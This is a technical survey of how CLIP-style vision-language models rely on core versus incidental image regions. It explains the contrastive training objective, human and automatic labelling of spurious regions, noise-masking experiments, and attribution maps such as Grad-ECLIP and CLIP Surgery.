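# Core and Incidental Image Regions in CLIP-Style Vision-Language Models

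## How CLIP scores an image against a text, and what makes a region core or incidental

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People use it to search image collections and to sort pictures into classes without training a classifier first, and larger systems such as LLaVA connect its image encoder to a language model. Several later families, such as OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, keep its design. All of these are CLIP-style models, meaning they have separate encoders for images and texts, which are trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors.

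The score is a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show which parts of the image produced it. Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a high score for "a photo of a duck" may come from the duck, the water or both. The model can label the bird correctly in all three cases.

### From picture and sentence to a number

In most CLIP models, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. The common ViT-B/16 version divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The encoder also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. This token collects information from the others, and its final state becomes the image vector.

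The collecting happens through attention, in layer after layer. From every token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the class token's query $q_{cls}$ with the key $k_i$ of each token $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

$$o_{cls} = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{cls}k_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{C}}\right) v_i$$

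Here $C$ is the length of the key vectors. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP*, the final states of the patch tokens do not affect the score. A patch affects it only through the information the class token receives from that patch, directly or through other patches. Patches also attend to one another, so by the last layers the token at the duck's position may carry a good deal of information about the pond. This is one reason tracing a score back to a place in the image takes some care.

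The text encoder is also a transformer, and the final state of its end-of-sentence token supplies the text vector. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $F_I$ and the text vector $F_T$:

$$s = \cos(F_I, F_T) = \frac{F_I F_T^{\top}}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and compares their vectors only at the end, so a photograph has the same image vector whichever sentence it is paired with.

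Zero-shot classification needs nothing more than this score. One writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. To obtain probabilities, one multiplies the cosines by a number known as the logit scale and applies the softmax. CLIP learns the scale in training, up to a ceiling of 100. At that ceiling the probability of class $c$ is

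$$p_c = \frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a duck on a pond scores 0.30 for "a photo of a duck" and 0.27 for "a photo of a goose", and these are the only two classes. The scaled scores are 30 and 27, and the probability of "duck" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95. If masking the water lowers the duck score to 0.28 and leaves the goose score at 0.27, the scaled gap shrinks from 3 to 1 and the probability falls to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

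The size of the effect depends on which number one reports. The cosine fell by a fifteenth, the probability fell by 22 percentage points, and the predicted label did not change. The change in probability also depends on the starting gap between the scores. If the goose had scored 0.20, the same loss of 0.02 would have barely moved the probability, from 0.99995 to 0.9997. A drop in one class's score also means little without its rivals' scores, because if masking the water had lowered the goose's score by 0.02 too, the probability would have stayed at 0.95.

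### Why training rewards scenery

CLIP learns from images and the captions that came with them on the web. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCLIP*, write out the loss in full. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, scale all vectors to length one, and let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$ times the logit scale. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ki}}}\right)$$

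The left-hand term trains the model to pick each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand term trains it to pick each caption's image from all the images. Batches often hold 16,000 pairs or more. SigLIP replaces the softmax with a sigmoid. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds captioning and self-supervised losses, but the image–text objective it extends still compares a whole picture with a whole text.

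The gradient of the image-to-text half of the loss shows how a training step changes the scores. If the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.7, the step pushes that caption's score up with strength 0.3 and pushes every other caption's score down in proportion to its probability. The loss has no term for location, so training gives equal credit to any visual cue that raises the right caption above the others. If the rest of the batch shows kitchens and cars, water distinguishes the duck photograph from them about as well as the duck's bill does. Water stops helping, and the model needs to use the duck, only when the batch includes similar scenes, such as a rowing boat on the same pond.

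Such competition is uncommon. Zhao, Huang and colleagues counted keyword combinations in 10 million web captions and found 219 that mentioned a bear and a river, of which 2 also specified inside or outside. The captions also tend to be short and only loosely matched to their pictures. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the consequence for birds in *SAGE*. If many pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" show a landbird in front of trees, training on them can align the phrase with the trees. The model may then give the landbird caption to a waterbird standing on land.

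How much weight does the scenery end up with? Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, derived an answer for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders. In their analysis the score is approximately a sum of products, each of one image feature and one text feature, and the weight on each product is how strongly those two features varied together in the training data. Their running example is cows on grass. Let $y'=\pm1$ be the class that a prompt names, $z_{core}$ a measurement of the animal with variance $\sigma^2$ around its class average, $z_{spu}$ a measurement of the ground, and $p$ the share of training pictures in which animal and ground go together in the usual way. The score of a picture against a prompt that mentions only the animal is then about

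$$(1+\sigma^2)\,y'z_{core} + (2p-1)\,y'z_{spu}$$

At $p=0.5$ the grass has no weight. At $p=0.9$ its weight is 0.8, even though the prompt never mentions grass. The cow's weight is 2 if $\sigma^2=1$. The $\sigma^2$ in the cow's weight comes from captions that describe how individual cows differ. If the captions contain only the word "cow", the cow's weight falls to 1, close to the grass's 0.8.

Xue and colleagues present this as good news for CLIP, which is partly justified. With $\sigma^2=1$ and animal and ground almost perfectly paired in training, their contrastive model correctly classifies 69 percent of the pictures in which the two disagree, while an ordinary supervised classifier gets at most a third right. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from almost the same equations but proves a more pessimistic theorem. The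 results differ because Xue and colleagues give animal and ground equal average strength, while Wang and colleagues make the background at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$ times as strong, or 1.5 times when $\sigma^2=1$, reasoning that it may take up much of the picture. Under that assumption, the model misclassifies roughly half or more of the mismatched pictures. Analyzing linear encoders cannot show which assumption suits real photographs, and the answer probably varies from picture to picture.

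Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures of nine object classes, each with its own background colour 80 percent of the time. The contrastive loss made the models little or no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background colour. This fits Xue and colleagues' cow-and-grass model, which benefits from captions that describe variation in the animal but hardly at all from captions that describe variation in the ground.

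A different pressure appears when many captions in a batch are true of the same image. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, split the training signal in two for chest X-rays, where "no pleural effusion" fits a large share of all images. Let $e$ be the target that puts everything on the paired text, $p$ the model's current probabilities, and $q$ an even spread over the $m$ texts in the batch that are true of the image. Then

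$$e - p = (q - p) + (e - q)$$

The part $q-p$ trains the model to recognize which texts are true. The part $e-q$ rewards it for singling out the paired text among equally true ones, which it can do only through cues without medical meaning, such as border markers or a device in the picture. Once the model has learned which texts are true, such a cue still earns a reward of $1-1/m$, where $m$ is the number of true texts, or 0.75 when there are four. Gao and colleagues saw the effect in heatmaps for an enlarged heart. The hottest point fell in the correct region in 39 percent of cases at the model's best checkpoint and in 21 percent by the end of training, while the training loss kept falling.

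They consider this pressure negligible for web data, because web captions are mostly specific to their images and $m$ is close to 1. (The short, vague captions that Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe seem to be an exception.) When $m=1$, the part $e-q$ vanishes, but $q-p$ still favours scenery such as water, because it helps to predict the right caption.

### What a region shows and what the model uses

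Papers on this subject define "spurious" in different ways. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of image classifiers, defines core attributes as features that are always part of the object, such as a dog's limbs, and spurious attributes as features that are likely to appear with the object but aren't part of it. It adds that even its formal version of these definitions is incomplete. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) calls the usual definition "a bit vague" and widens the core to whatever a viewer perceives as part of the object, so if an image generator draws a gymnast with three legs, all three are core. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines a spurious correlation as a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but becomes unreliable when the data change. The first two definitions concern the contents of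 a picture and the third concerns statistics, but a feature can meet any of them without a given model using it.

A region is core if it shows what the text describes and incidental if it doesn't. One can settle this without running the model, by asking people or a segmentation program to mark the duck. Whether the model uses the region is a separate question, which only an experiment or a trace through the network can answer. For an image of a bird on water and the text "a photo of a duck", the answers to the two questions combine as follows.

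| Region | Shows what the text describes? | Model uses it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duck's head and bill | Yes (core) | Yes: masking it lowers the score | Reliance on the object |
| The duck's tail | Yes (core) | No: masking it changes nothing | Unused evidence |
| The water | No (incidental) | Yes: masking it lowers the score | Spurious reliance |
| A strip of sky | No (incidental) | No: masking it changes nothing | Harmless background |

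Spurious reliance is the model's use of an incidental region or attribute to reach its score or prediction. This reliance can lower a score as well as raise it. For example, a lawn under a duck may lower the duck score, in which case masking the lawn raises it.

Whether CLIP relies on a core or an incidental region does not settle whether its prediction is correct. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a water ouzel, a small diving bird, that CLIP labels correctly because of the surrounding water. It also shows a jaguar that CLIP labels "cheetah" even though the heatmap lies on the animal. Someone looking only at accuracy would count the ouzel as a success and might blame the jaguar's background for the error.

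### Core depends on the text

The water in the duck photograph is incidental to "a photo of a duck" but core to "a duck on a lake", because the lake is part of what the second text describes. The image and its vector are the same in both cases. If removing the water did not lower the score for "a duck on a lake", the score would not reflect the "on a lake" part of the text.

Heatmaps can change with the text in this way. For one photograph of a person in the snow, the Grad-ECLIP method of Zhao, Wang and colleagues highlights the area around the hands when the text is "holding" and the legs when it is "standing". With "standing", it also highlights some sticks in the background, probably because they stand upright in the snow. It is unclear whether the sticks are core, since the word literally describes them but few people would have marked them in advance.

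Ambiguous texts raise the same difficulty. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 cases in which CLIP models fail in one of four recurrent ways, only one of which is relying on the wrong visual surroundings. Another involves words with two meanings, such as "crane", where the core region depends on whether the text means the bird or the machine. A third involves writing inside the picture. If the text is "a photo of a duck", the word "duck" printed on a sign is closely related to it but incidental, because the word does not show a duck.

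Classification prompts name an object and little else, so nearly all scenery is incidental. In retrieval, where the model ranks full captions for an image, the scenery is often core because captions mention settings such as beaches and kitchens. Comparing results across tasks therefore requires some care.

### Evidence or shortcut

Arguably, a model should use the water, since ducks spend their time on it and the surroundings may be the best information available when a bird is small or half hidden. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, and the setting helps with that task. The analysis by Xue and colleagues partly supports this argument. In the cow-and-grass model, the supervised classifier that relies on the grass is slightly more accurate than the contrastive one as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

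The opposing argument is that people expect a high score to mean the named object is in the picture. If water can raise the score for "duck", a search for ducks will also return empty ponds. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023), CLIP's top caption for a baseball picture with no visible bat mentioned a bat, and its top caption for another picture still contained the word "food" after the food had been edited out. Objects in common datasets usually appear in characteristic settings, as *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes of MSCOCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, so a test on similar pictures would seldom reveal that CLIP relies on the setting.

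In the duck and goose example, the odds for "duck" were $e^{1}$ (about 2.7 to 1) without the water and $e^{3}$ (about 20 to 1) with it, so the water multiplied the odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. That factor is reasonable if, among photographs of birds that look like this one, water is about 7.4 times as common behind ducks as behind geese. Geese also live near water, so the true ratio is probably much smaller, and in a test set with balanced backgrounds it is exactly 1. Masking can measure the factor of 7.4, but the ratio to compare it with has to come from the kind of images the model will be used on.

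## How studies decide which regions count as core

To test whether CLIP relies on the water in a photo of a duck, researchers need someone or something to mark the water and label it as incidental. These labels come from crowd workers, hand-drawn outlines, segmentation programs and, more recently, other AI models. Some of the newest labels come from CLIP itself, which can hide the reliance that the test is meant to detect.

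### Asking people about a model's features

ImageNet, the usual source of test pictures, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to outline every incidental object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi reduced the work by asking people about the internal features of a classifier. They used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that had been adversarially trained, which means trained on pictures altered to cause errors. In such models, called robust models, single neurons near the output often respond to things people can recognize, such as a bird's head or a stretch of water.

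The network has 2,048 of these neurons. To find the ones that matter for class $i$, Singla and Feizi took the average activation $\bar r_j(i)$ of neuron $j$ over the pictures that the network assigns to the class, and multiplied it by the weight $w_{i,j}$ that connects the neuron to the class:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

The researchers kept the five neurons with the highest values for each class. For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five pictures that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture shows that the neuron responds to the wires.

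The workers also saw the name and definition of the class and three typical pictures. They said whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or background. Five workers judged each neuron, and it counted as spurious if most of them chose separate object or background. Singla and Feizi tested 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes, and 160 counted as spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

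Singla and Feizi then extended each judgement to more pictures. For each neuron, they took the 65 training pictures of the class that activate it most. They scaled the neuron's activation map to run from 0 to 1, stretched it to the size of the picture, and used it as a soft mask, with values near 1 where the neuron responds strongly. To check the masks, they showed workers the heatmaps for the five highest and five lowest activations among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers thought that both sets highlighted the same thing.

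Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, covered the remaining classes in the same way. They labeled 4,370 class-neuron pairs as core and 630 as spurious, then repeated the check with 260 pictures per pair. It succeeded for 96 percent of the core pairs and 87 percent of the spurious ones. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski". The labels therefore apply to a class name and would need revising for a prompt such as "a marmot on a mountain".

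The labels also depend on the network that supplied the neurons. If CLIP relies on a cue that the robust ResNet-50 does not use, the dataset has no mask for it. Five neurons per class is a small number, and Singla and Feizi found more spurious ones at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, so examining more neurons would probably reveal others. Researchers still need an experiment to find out whether CLIP uses a cue that the workers labelled spurious.

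### Adding noise to a labelled region

The experiment in both papers adds random noise inside a mask and measures accuracy again. For a picture $x$ with mask $m$, the altered picture is

$$x^* = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength, usually 0.25. If a model doesn't use a region, noise there should leave its accuracy alone. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to painting the region black because classifiers have not trained on pictures with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might come from the strangeness of the picture. Noise at this strength also leaves the contents recognizable, which limits the damage when a mask strays onto the object.

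Singla and colleagues ran the test on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 in 2022, before SigLIP and SigLIP 2 existed. The table shows some of their results for individual spurious masks, each based on 65 pictures. The last two columns give the drops for two classifiers trained with ImageNet labels, one of which has the same architecture as the CLIP model.

| Class | CLIP accuracy before noise | CLIP accuracy after noise | CLIP drop (points) | ResNet-50 drop (points) | Supervised ViT-B/32 drop (points) |
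|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain tent | 87.7% | 12.3% | 75.4 | 47.7 | 20.0 |
| Cougar | 83.1% | 10.8% | 72.3 | 43.1 | 6.2 |
| Three-toed sloth | 67.7% | 0.0% | 67.7 | 64.6 | 4.6 |
| Loggerhead turtle | 84.6% | 30.8% | 53.8 | 73.8 | 30.8 |
| Police van | 72.3% | 69.2% | 3.1 | 44.6 | 13.8 |

CLIP recognized 57 of the 65 mountain tents without the noise and 8 with it. For the police van, the noise hardly affected CLIP's accuracy but lowered the ResNet-50's by almost 45 points, so a cue that matters to one model may not matter to another. These examples come from a gallery of spurious features and don't show how common such large drops are.

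The masks are too loose for the 75-point drop to measure the share of mountain tents that CLIP recognizes by their surroundings. Singla and colleagues show a spurious mask that covers much of the object as well as the background. With a heatmap like the one of the cougar and the wires, some of the noise would land on the cougar. The same kind of noise in the same places caused only small drops for the supervised ViT-B/32, which still recognized most of the objects. This is some evidence that the noise left the objects recognizable. However, the test pictures come from ImageNet's training set, so that model had already trained on them and CLIP probably had a harder task.

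For their overall comparison of 42 models, Singla and colleagues therefore stopped using the spurious masks. They merged each picture's core masks, widened the result, and treated everything outside it as non-core. Noise outside the core lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 73.1 to 65.4 percent. They call the second figure "core accuracy" because the core remains intact. Noise on the core instead lowered accuracy to 55.8 percent. On average, corrupting the object lowered CLIP's accuracy more than twice as much as corrupting the rest.

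Widening the masks may have biased this result. Singla and colleagues enlarged the core masks because the originals often missed part of the object, but the procedure extends a mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction on a picture 224 pixels wide. An object 100 pixels across can get a core region about 160 pixels across, with more than twice the area. Noise added to the core region of a duck picture would then also fall on the water next to the duck, and this could account for some of the 17-point loss.

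### Outlining objects by hand

Hand-drawn outlines avoid much of this looseness. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck. Crowd workers outlined the whole object in each picture and any of 18 attributes present, such as a beak, wheels or horns. To qualify, workers had to reproduce reference outlines with an average intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7. IoU is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together, so identical masks score 1 and masks that don't overlap score 0. In later spot checks the workers averaged 0.745, so even careful human outlines of small parts differ a good deal.

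Moayeri and colleagues added noise to the object and to the background separately, at seven strengths and ten times per strength. A simple comparison of the two accuracies would be misleading, because a model that tolerates noise well loses little in either case. They therefore divided the gap by the largest gap possible at the model's average accuracy. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the foreground, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

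$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A model that scores 80 percent with a noisy background and 60 percent with a noisy object has a mean of 70 percent. The largest gap possible at that mean is 60 points (100 against 40), so the model's 20-point gap gives an RFS of 20/60, or 0.33.

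CLIP models, both convolutional networks and transformers, tended to have lower RFS than ordinarily trained models of the same architecture. SimCLR, which uses a similar contrastive method but trains on images without captions, also scored low, so captions can't be the whole explanation. Results also depended heavily on the class. For ships, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object across models, and heatmaps highlighted water and coasts. The trends held when Moayeri and colleagues added the same total noise to the object and the background, rather than the same noise per pixel, which puts more total noise into the larger region.

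The experiment used a new classifier, trained on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder with the ten RIVAL10 labels, rather than CLIP's zero-shot predictions. Few of the other nine classes are likely to appear on open water, so the sea is a useful cue for this classifier to recognize ships, whatever CLIP would do with the prompt "a photo of a ship". The result shows that CLIP's image vectors contain background information that a classifier can use.

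Singla and colleagues applied the same formula to zero-shot CLIP, using their core masks in place of outlines. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.12, the lowest of their 42 models, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary ResNet-50. They conclude that zero-shot CLIP transformers are highly susceptible to spurious features. The underlying accuracies suggest a milder conclusion, because noise outside the core lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in both models, 7.7 points for CLIP and 7.8 for the ResNet-50. The scores differ mainly because noise on the core lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 17 points, compared with 35 for the ResNet-50. CLIP's low score shows that it distinguished less sharply between the two regions, but is little evidence that background noise affected it more.

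### Automatic masks, and the bucket problem

Segmentation programs now do most of this outlining. Agarwal and colleagues used GroundedSAM, which finds objects that match a text prompt and traces their outlines. They compared its masks with those of ImageNet-S, a set of 12,419 ImageNet validation pictures with segmentation labels for 919 classes, and found an average IoU of 0.93. This suggests that the program outlines the foreground very accurately in ordinary photographs of ImageNet objects. It could still fail on small or cluttered objects without lowering the average much, though Agarwal and colleagues also show good masks for some animals that are mostly hidden.

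Approximate masks are good enough for some purposes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) computed its spuriousness scores for ImageNet-S pictures with both segmentation masks and plain rectangles around the objects. The two sets of scores usually differed by less than 0.05, with larger differences for diagonal or sparse objects, which leave much of the rectangle empty. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) handles uncertain edges by making two masks at different thresholds, one to cut out the object with little background and another to extract the background with little of the object. A noise test could also use two masks and add no noise to the uncertain strip between them.

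Choosing the prompt is harder. Agarwal and colleagues gave GroundedSAM the class name followed by "foreground objects" so that the mask would include distracting objects. In one of their ImageNet pictures, CLIP's heatmap falls on a bucket and the prediction is wrong. With this prompt, the bucket is in the foreground mask, although it is incidental to the correct label. If CLIP had answered "bucket", the bucket would be core to that answer.

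Foreground is therefore not the same as core, since it includes whatever stands out from the scenery, whether or not the text describes it. For "a photo of a duck", a second bird or a boat on the pond is foreground but incidental. For "a photo of a lake", the water is core, although most programs would call it background. Agarwal and colleagues use their masks to sort errors into foreground-driven and background-driven ones. Because the bucket counts as foreground, their share of background-driven errors doesn't include errors from relying on other objects. Prompting with the class name alone would leave the bucket outside the mask, but would then group it with the grass and the sky. Separating the named object, other objects and the scenery takes one mask for the named object and another for the remaining objects.

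In 2021, *Salient ImageNet* distinguished separate objects, such as the wires near a cougar, from background by offering its workers both labels. Its masks are blurry and cover only the cues that one network uses, while GroundedSAM produces sharp masks for any picture.

### Letting a model judge what is core

Some newer work also uses a model to judge which regions are core. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) divides images into segments according to how strongly each area contributes to the tested model's prediction. A large vision-language model then identifies the segments that seem spurious. Unlike the masks in *Salient ImageNet*, these segments are based on the tested model's predictions, so they can include cues that no other network uses. However, they are only as good as the attribution map used to make them, and testing that map would require labels from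 another source.

Choi and Lim (2025) automate the whole process in *ConceptScope*. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's patch vectors down into many concepts, with only a few active at a time. The patches where a concept is active form a rough mask for it. For each class, they sort the concepts into three kinds. Target concepts are needed to recognize the class, context concepts merely accompany it, and bias concepts are context concepts that accompany it unusually often, such as beaches for sea turtles.

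To separate target from context, they measure how the similarity score changes when they mask the concept and when they keep only the concept. Let $s$ be the score of the full picture, $s_{-c}$ the score without concept $c$, and $s_{c}$ the score with $c$ alone. Averaged over the pictures of a class, necessity, sufficiency and the combined alignment score are

$$N = \frac{s}{s_{-c}}, \qquad S = \frac{s_{c}}{s}, \qquad A = \frac{N+S}{2}$$

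Concepts whose $A$ is far enough above the average for the class become targets.

Suppose the duck photograph contains only a duck and water, and scores 0.30 as a whole, 0.28 with the duck alone and 0.22 with the water alone. Then $A = (0.30/0.22 + 0.28/0.30)/2$, or about 1.15, for the duck and about 0.90 for the water, so the duck is correctly ranked as the better candidate for a target concept. If CLIP instead relied mainly on the water, and the duck alone scored 0.22 and the water alone 0.28, the two values of $A$ would swap and the water would look like the target. Because $A$ is calculated from CLIP's own scores, scenery looks essential when CLIP relies on it strongly enough.

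This circularity matters less for describing datasets, which is Choi and Lim's purpose. In a test of whether the method can find known biases, the top ten pictures it retrieved from Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, all showed the right background. But the method needs an independent check if it is used to produce labels for testing CLIP. Its masks are also coarse, with one value per patch on a 16 × 16 grid, and Choi and Lim report weaker results for small objects.

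Zawish and Davy (September 2026) face a different form of the same difficulty in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*. They group an image's patches into clusters and have to decide which cluster is the object. For datasets where they expect the background to be the spurious cue, they label as the object whichever cluster matches a general prompt, such as "a photo of a bird", less closely. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they reverse the rule. They report that background patches in Waterbirds match the prompt better than the bird does, and explain this by CLIP's training. But at least part of that finding follows from the rule, which defines the object as the cluster that matches less closely. Object outlines drawn by people or a segmentation program would show how much of the finding holds without that rule.

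### When the incidental attribute is inside the object

CelebA needs a different rule because its incidental attribute, gender, is part of the person. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender should not affect the answer. An outline of the person contains both the hair and every visible sign of gender, so adding noise outside the outline or masking that region can't reveal whether CLIP uses gender. Either change may also reduce accuracy. In Zawish and Davy's experiments, masking the background lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 79.6 to 65.2 percent.

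Finer outlines help only a little. One could outline the hair separately, as RIVAL10 does with beaks and wheels, but its length and style also carry information about gender. The same limit applies to seven of RIVAL10's 18 attributes, including "wet", "hairy" and "metallic". Because these describe the whole object, Moayeri and colleagues outline all of it, so noise inside the outline of a wet dog corrupts both the wetness and the dog. Singla and Feizi likewise warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps can't show.

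The remaining option is to label each picture instead of each region. CelebA records both hair colour and gender, so a study can compare CLIP's accuracy on blond men, blond women, and non-blond men and women. If CLIP does much worse on blond men, something correlated with gender is probably affecting the prediction, though that could also be lighting, hair length or how clearly the hair shows. *ConceptScope* can help find such attributes because two concepts can be active in the same patches. The top ten pictures in its bias test were all correct on CelebA too. But its necessity and sufficiency scores depend on masking, and masking a concept that covers the face also removes the face.

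## Reading relevance from the model's own features and gradients

Masking a region can damage its surroundings, and every mask requires another pass through the network. Some methods avoid both problems by leaving the picture unchanged and building an attribution map from values CLIP already computes, such as patch vectors and attention weights, or from the gradients of the score. Zhao and colleagues timed their own such method, Grad-ECLIP, at under 0.02 seconds per picture, compared with more than six seconds for RISE, which masks the picture at random many times. The main risk is that a patch vector can resemble the text without having influenced the score.

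### Comparing each patch with the text

The last layer of the image encoder produces a vector for every patch as well as for the class token. The simplest map projects each patch's final vector $p_i$ into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, and takes its cosine with the text vector:

$$m_i = \frac{p_i F_T^{\top}}{\|p_i\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so every map has a brightest patch, even if the text doesn't fit the picture at all.

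Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that background patches matched an object's name better, on average, than patches on the object did, an effect they call "opposite visualization". In a map of how well each patch matches "a photo of a duck", for example, the background would tend to be brighter than the duck. The effect appeared in all five OpenAI CLIP models they tested, which included both transformers and convolutional networks. They measured it by subtracting the map's average value outside the object's outline from the average inside. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of outlined objects, the difference was −18.6 for ViT-B/16, on a scale from −100 to 100.

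Li and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the model at a time. They replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, a network trained without captions whose attention follows objects closely, but the map stayed reversed. Next they froze CLIP and trained new projection layers on its patch vectors, using different methods to pool the patches into one image vector. The contrast was −13.9 with attention pooling, −4.1 with plain averaging and +16.7 with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each channel.

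They conclude that average-like pooling causes a "semantic shift". For each channel, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. When they switched from max pooling to CLIP's attention pooling, that patch moved between object and background for about 194 of 512 channels. This evidence is indirect, because the patch closest to an average may not have contributed much to it.

ECLIP, the proposed remedy, uses max pooling to train new projection layers on 3 million captioned pictures, with DINO's attention emphasizing salient objects. It raised the contrast to 26.2. But CLIP doesn't use these layers to compute its own score, and DINO's attention biases them towards objects, so an ECLIP map can't show whether CLIP relies on the water.

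Li and colleagues also tried inverting the original map by replacing each value $m$ with $1-m$, a method they call RCLIP. It needs no training, and for ViT-B/16 it outlined objects in the COCO photographs slightly better than ECLIP did. The patch vectors evidently separate objects from backgrounds, but the original map gives backgrounds the higher values. Inverting the map adds no information about how CLIP reached its score, so the better outlines are not evidence that the map is more faithful.

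### CLIP Surgery

A year later, the same group gave a different explanation in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), attributing the problem to the attention between patches. Each patch's query is compared with the other patches' keys, but CLIP's training doesn't require the best-matching patches to show the same thing. The final vector for a patch on the duck may therefore come mostly from patches on the pond.

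Their method, CLIP Surgery, compares values with values instead:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Here $V$ holds the value vectors of all patches and $s$ is a scaling factor. Each patch now draws mainly on patches that resemble it. The method also skips the feed-forward blocks, small networks that process each token separately after attention. Li and colleagues found that the output of the last feed-forward block matched the correct label less well than CLIP's image vectors match wrong labels. To avoid disrupting the network, they keep the original computation running and sum the revised attention outputs on a parallel path.

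This corrects the reversal but leaves bright specks in irrelevant places. Similar specks appear when the text is an empty string, so they probably have little to do with the named class. CLIP Surgery removes them by subtracting what a patch has in common with all the texts on a list. If all texts have equal weight, the new value for patch $i$ and text $t$ is

$$m_{i,t} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t'=1}^{N} m_{i,t'}$$

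The actual method gives somewhat more weight to texts that match the whole picture well. On Pascal Context, a more densely labelled set of photographs, the new attention path raised the contrast for ViT-B/16 from −16.7 to 31.2, and the subtraction raised it further to 34.3.

The subtraction makes the map depend on the list of texts. Suppose a water patch has a cosine of 0.22 with both "duck" and "goose" and 0.12 with "car". The patch's value for "duck" is 0 if the only other text is "goose" and 0.05 if it is "car". The map is still useful for explaining why the picture matches "duck" better than a particular foil, provided one reports the foil.

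In the CLIP Surgery paper, Li and colleagues compared several maps, including one from the older method Grad-CAM, on Pascal VOC using ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM weights each feature channel by its average gradient and adds up the channels.

| Map | How it differs from the plain patch–text map | Contrast between object and background | Mean IoU with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch–text map | – | −19.9 | 17.4% |
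| Grad-CAM | Weights channels by gradients | −14.5 | 17.9% |
| RCLIP | Inverts the map | 18.5 | 37.4% |
| ECLIP | Uses newly trained projection layers | 28.8 | 48.5% |
| CLIP Surgery | Changes the attention and subtracts shared features | 41.6 | 55.8% |

A map scores well in both columns if it highlights the object. If CLIP recognized a duck from the water in the image, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly.

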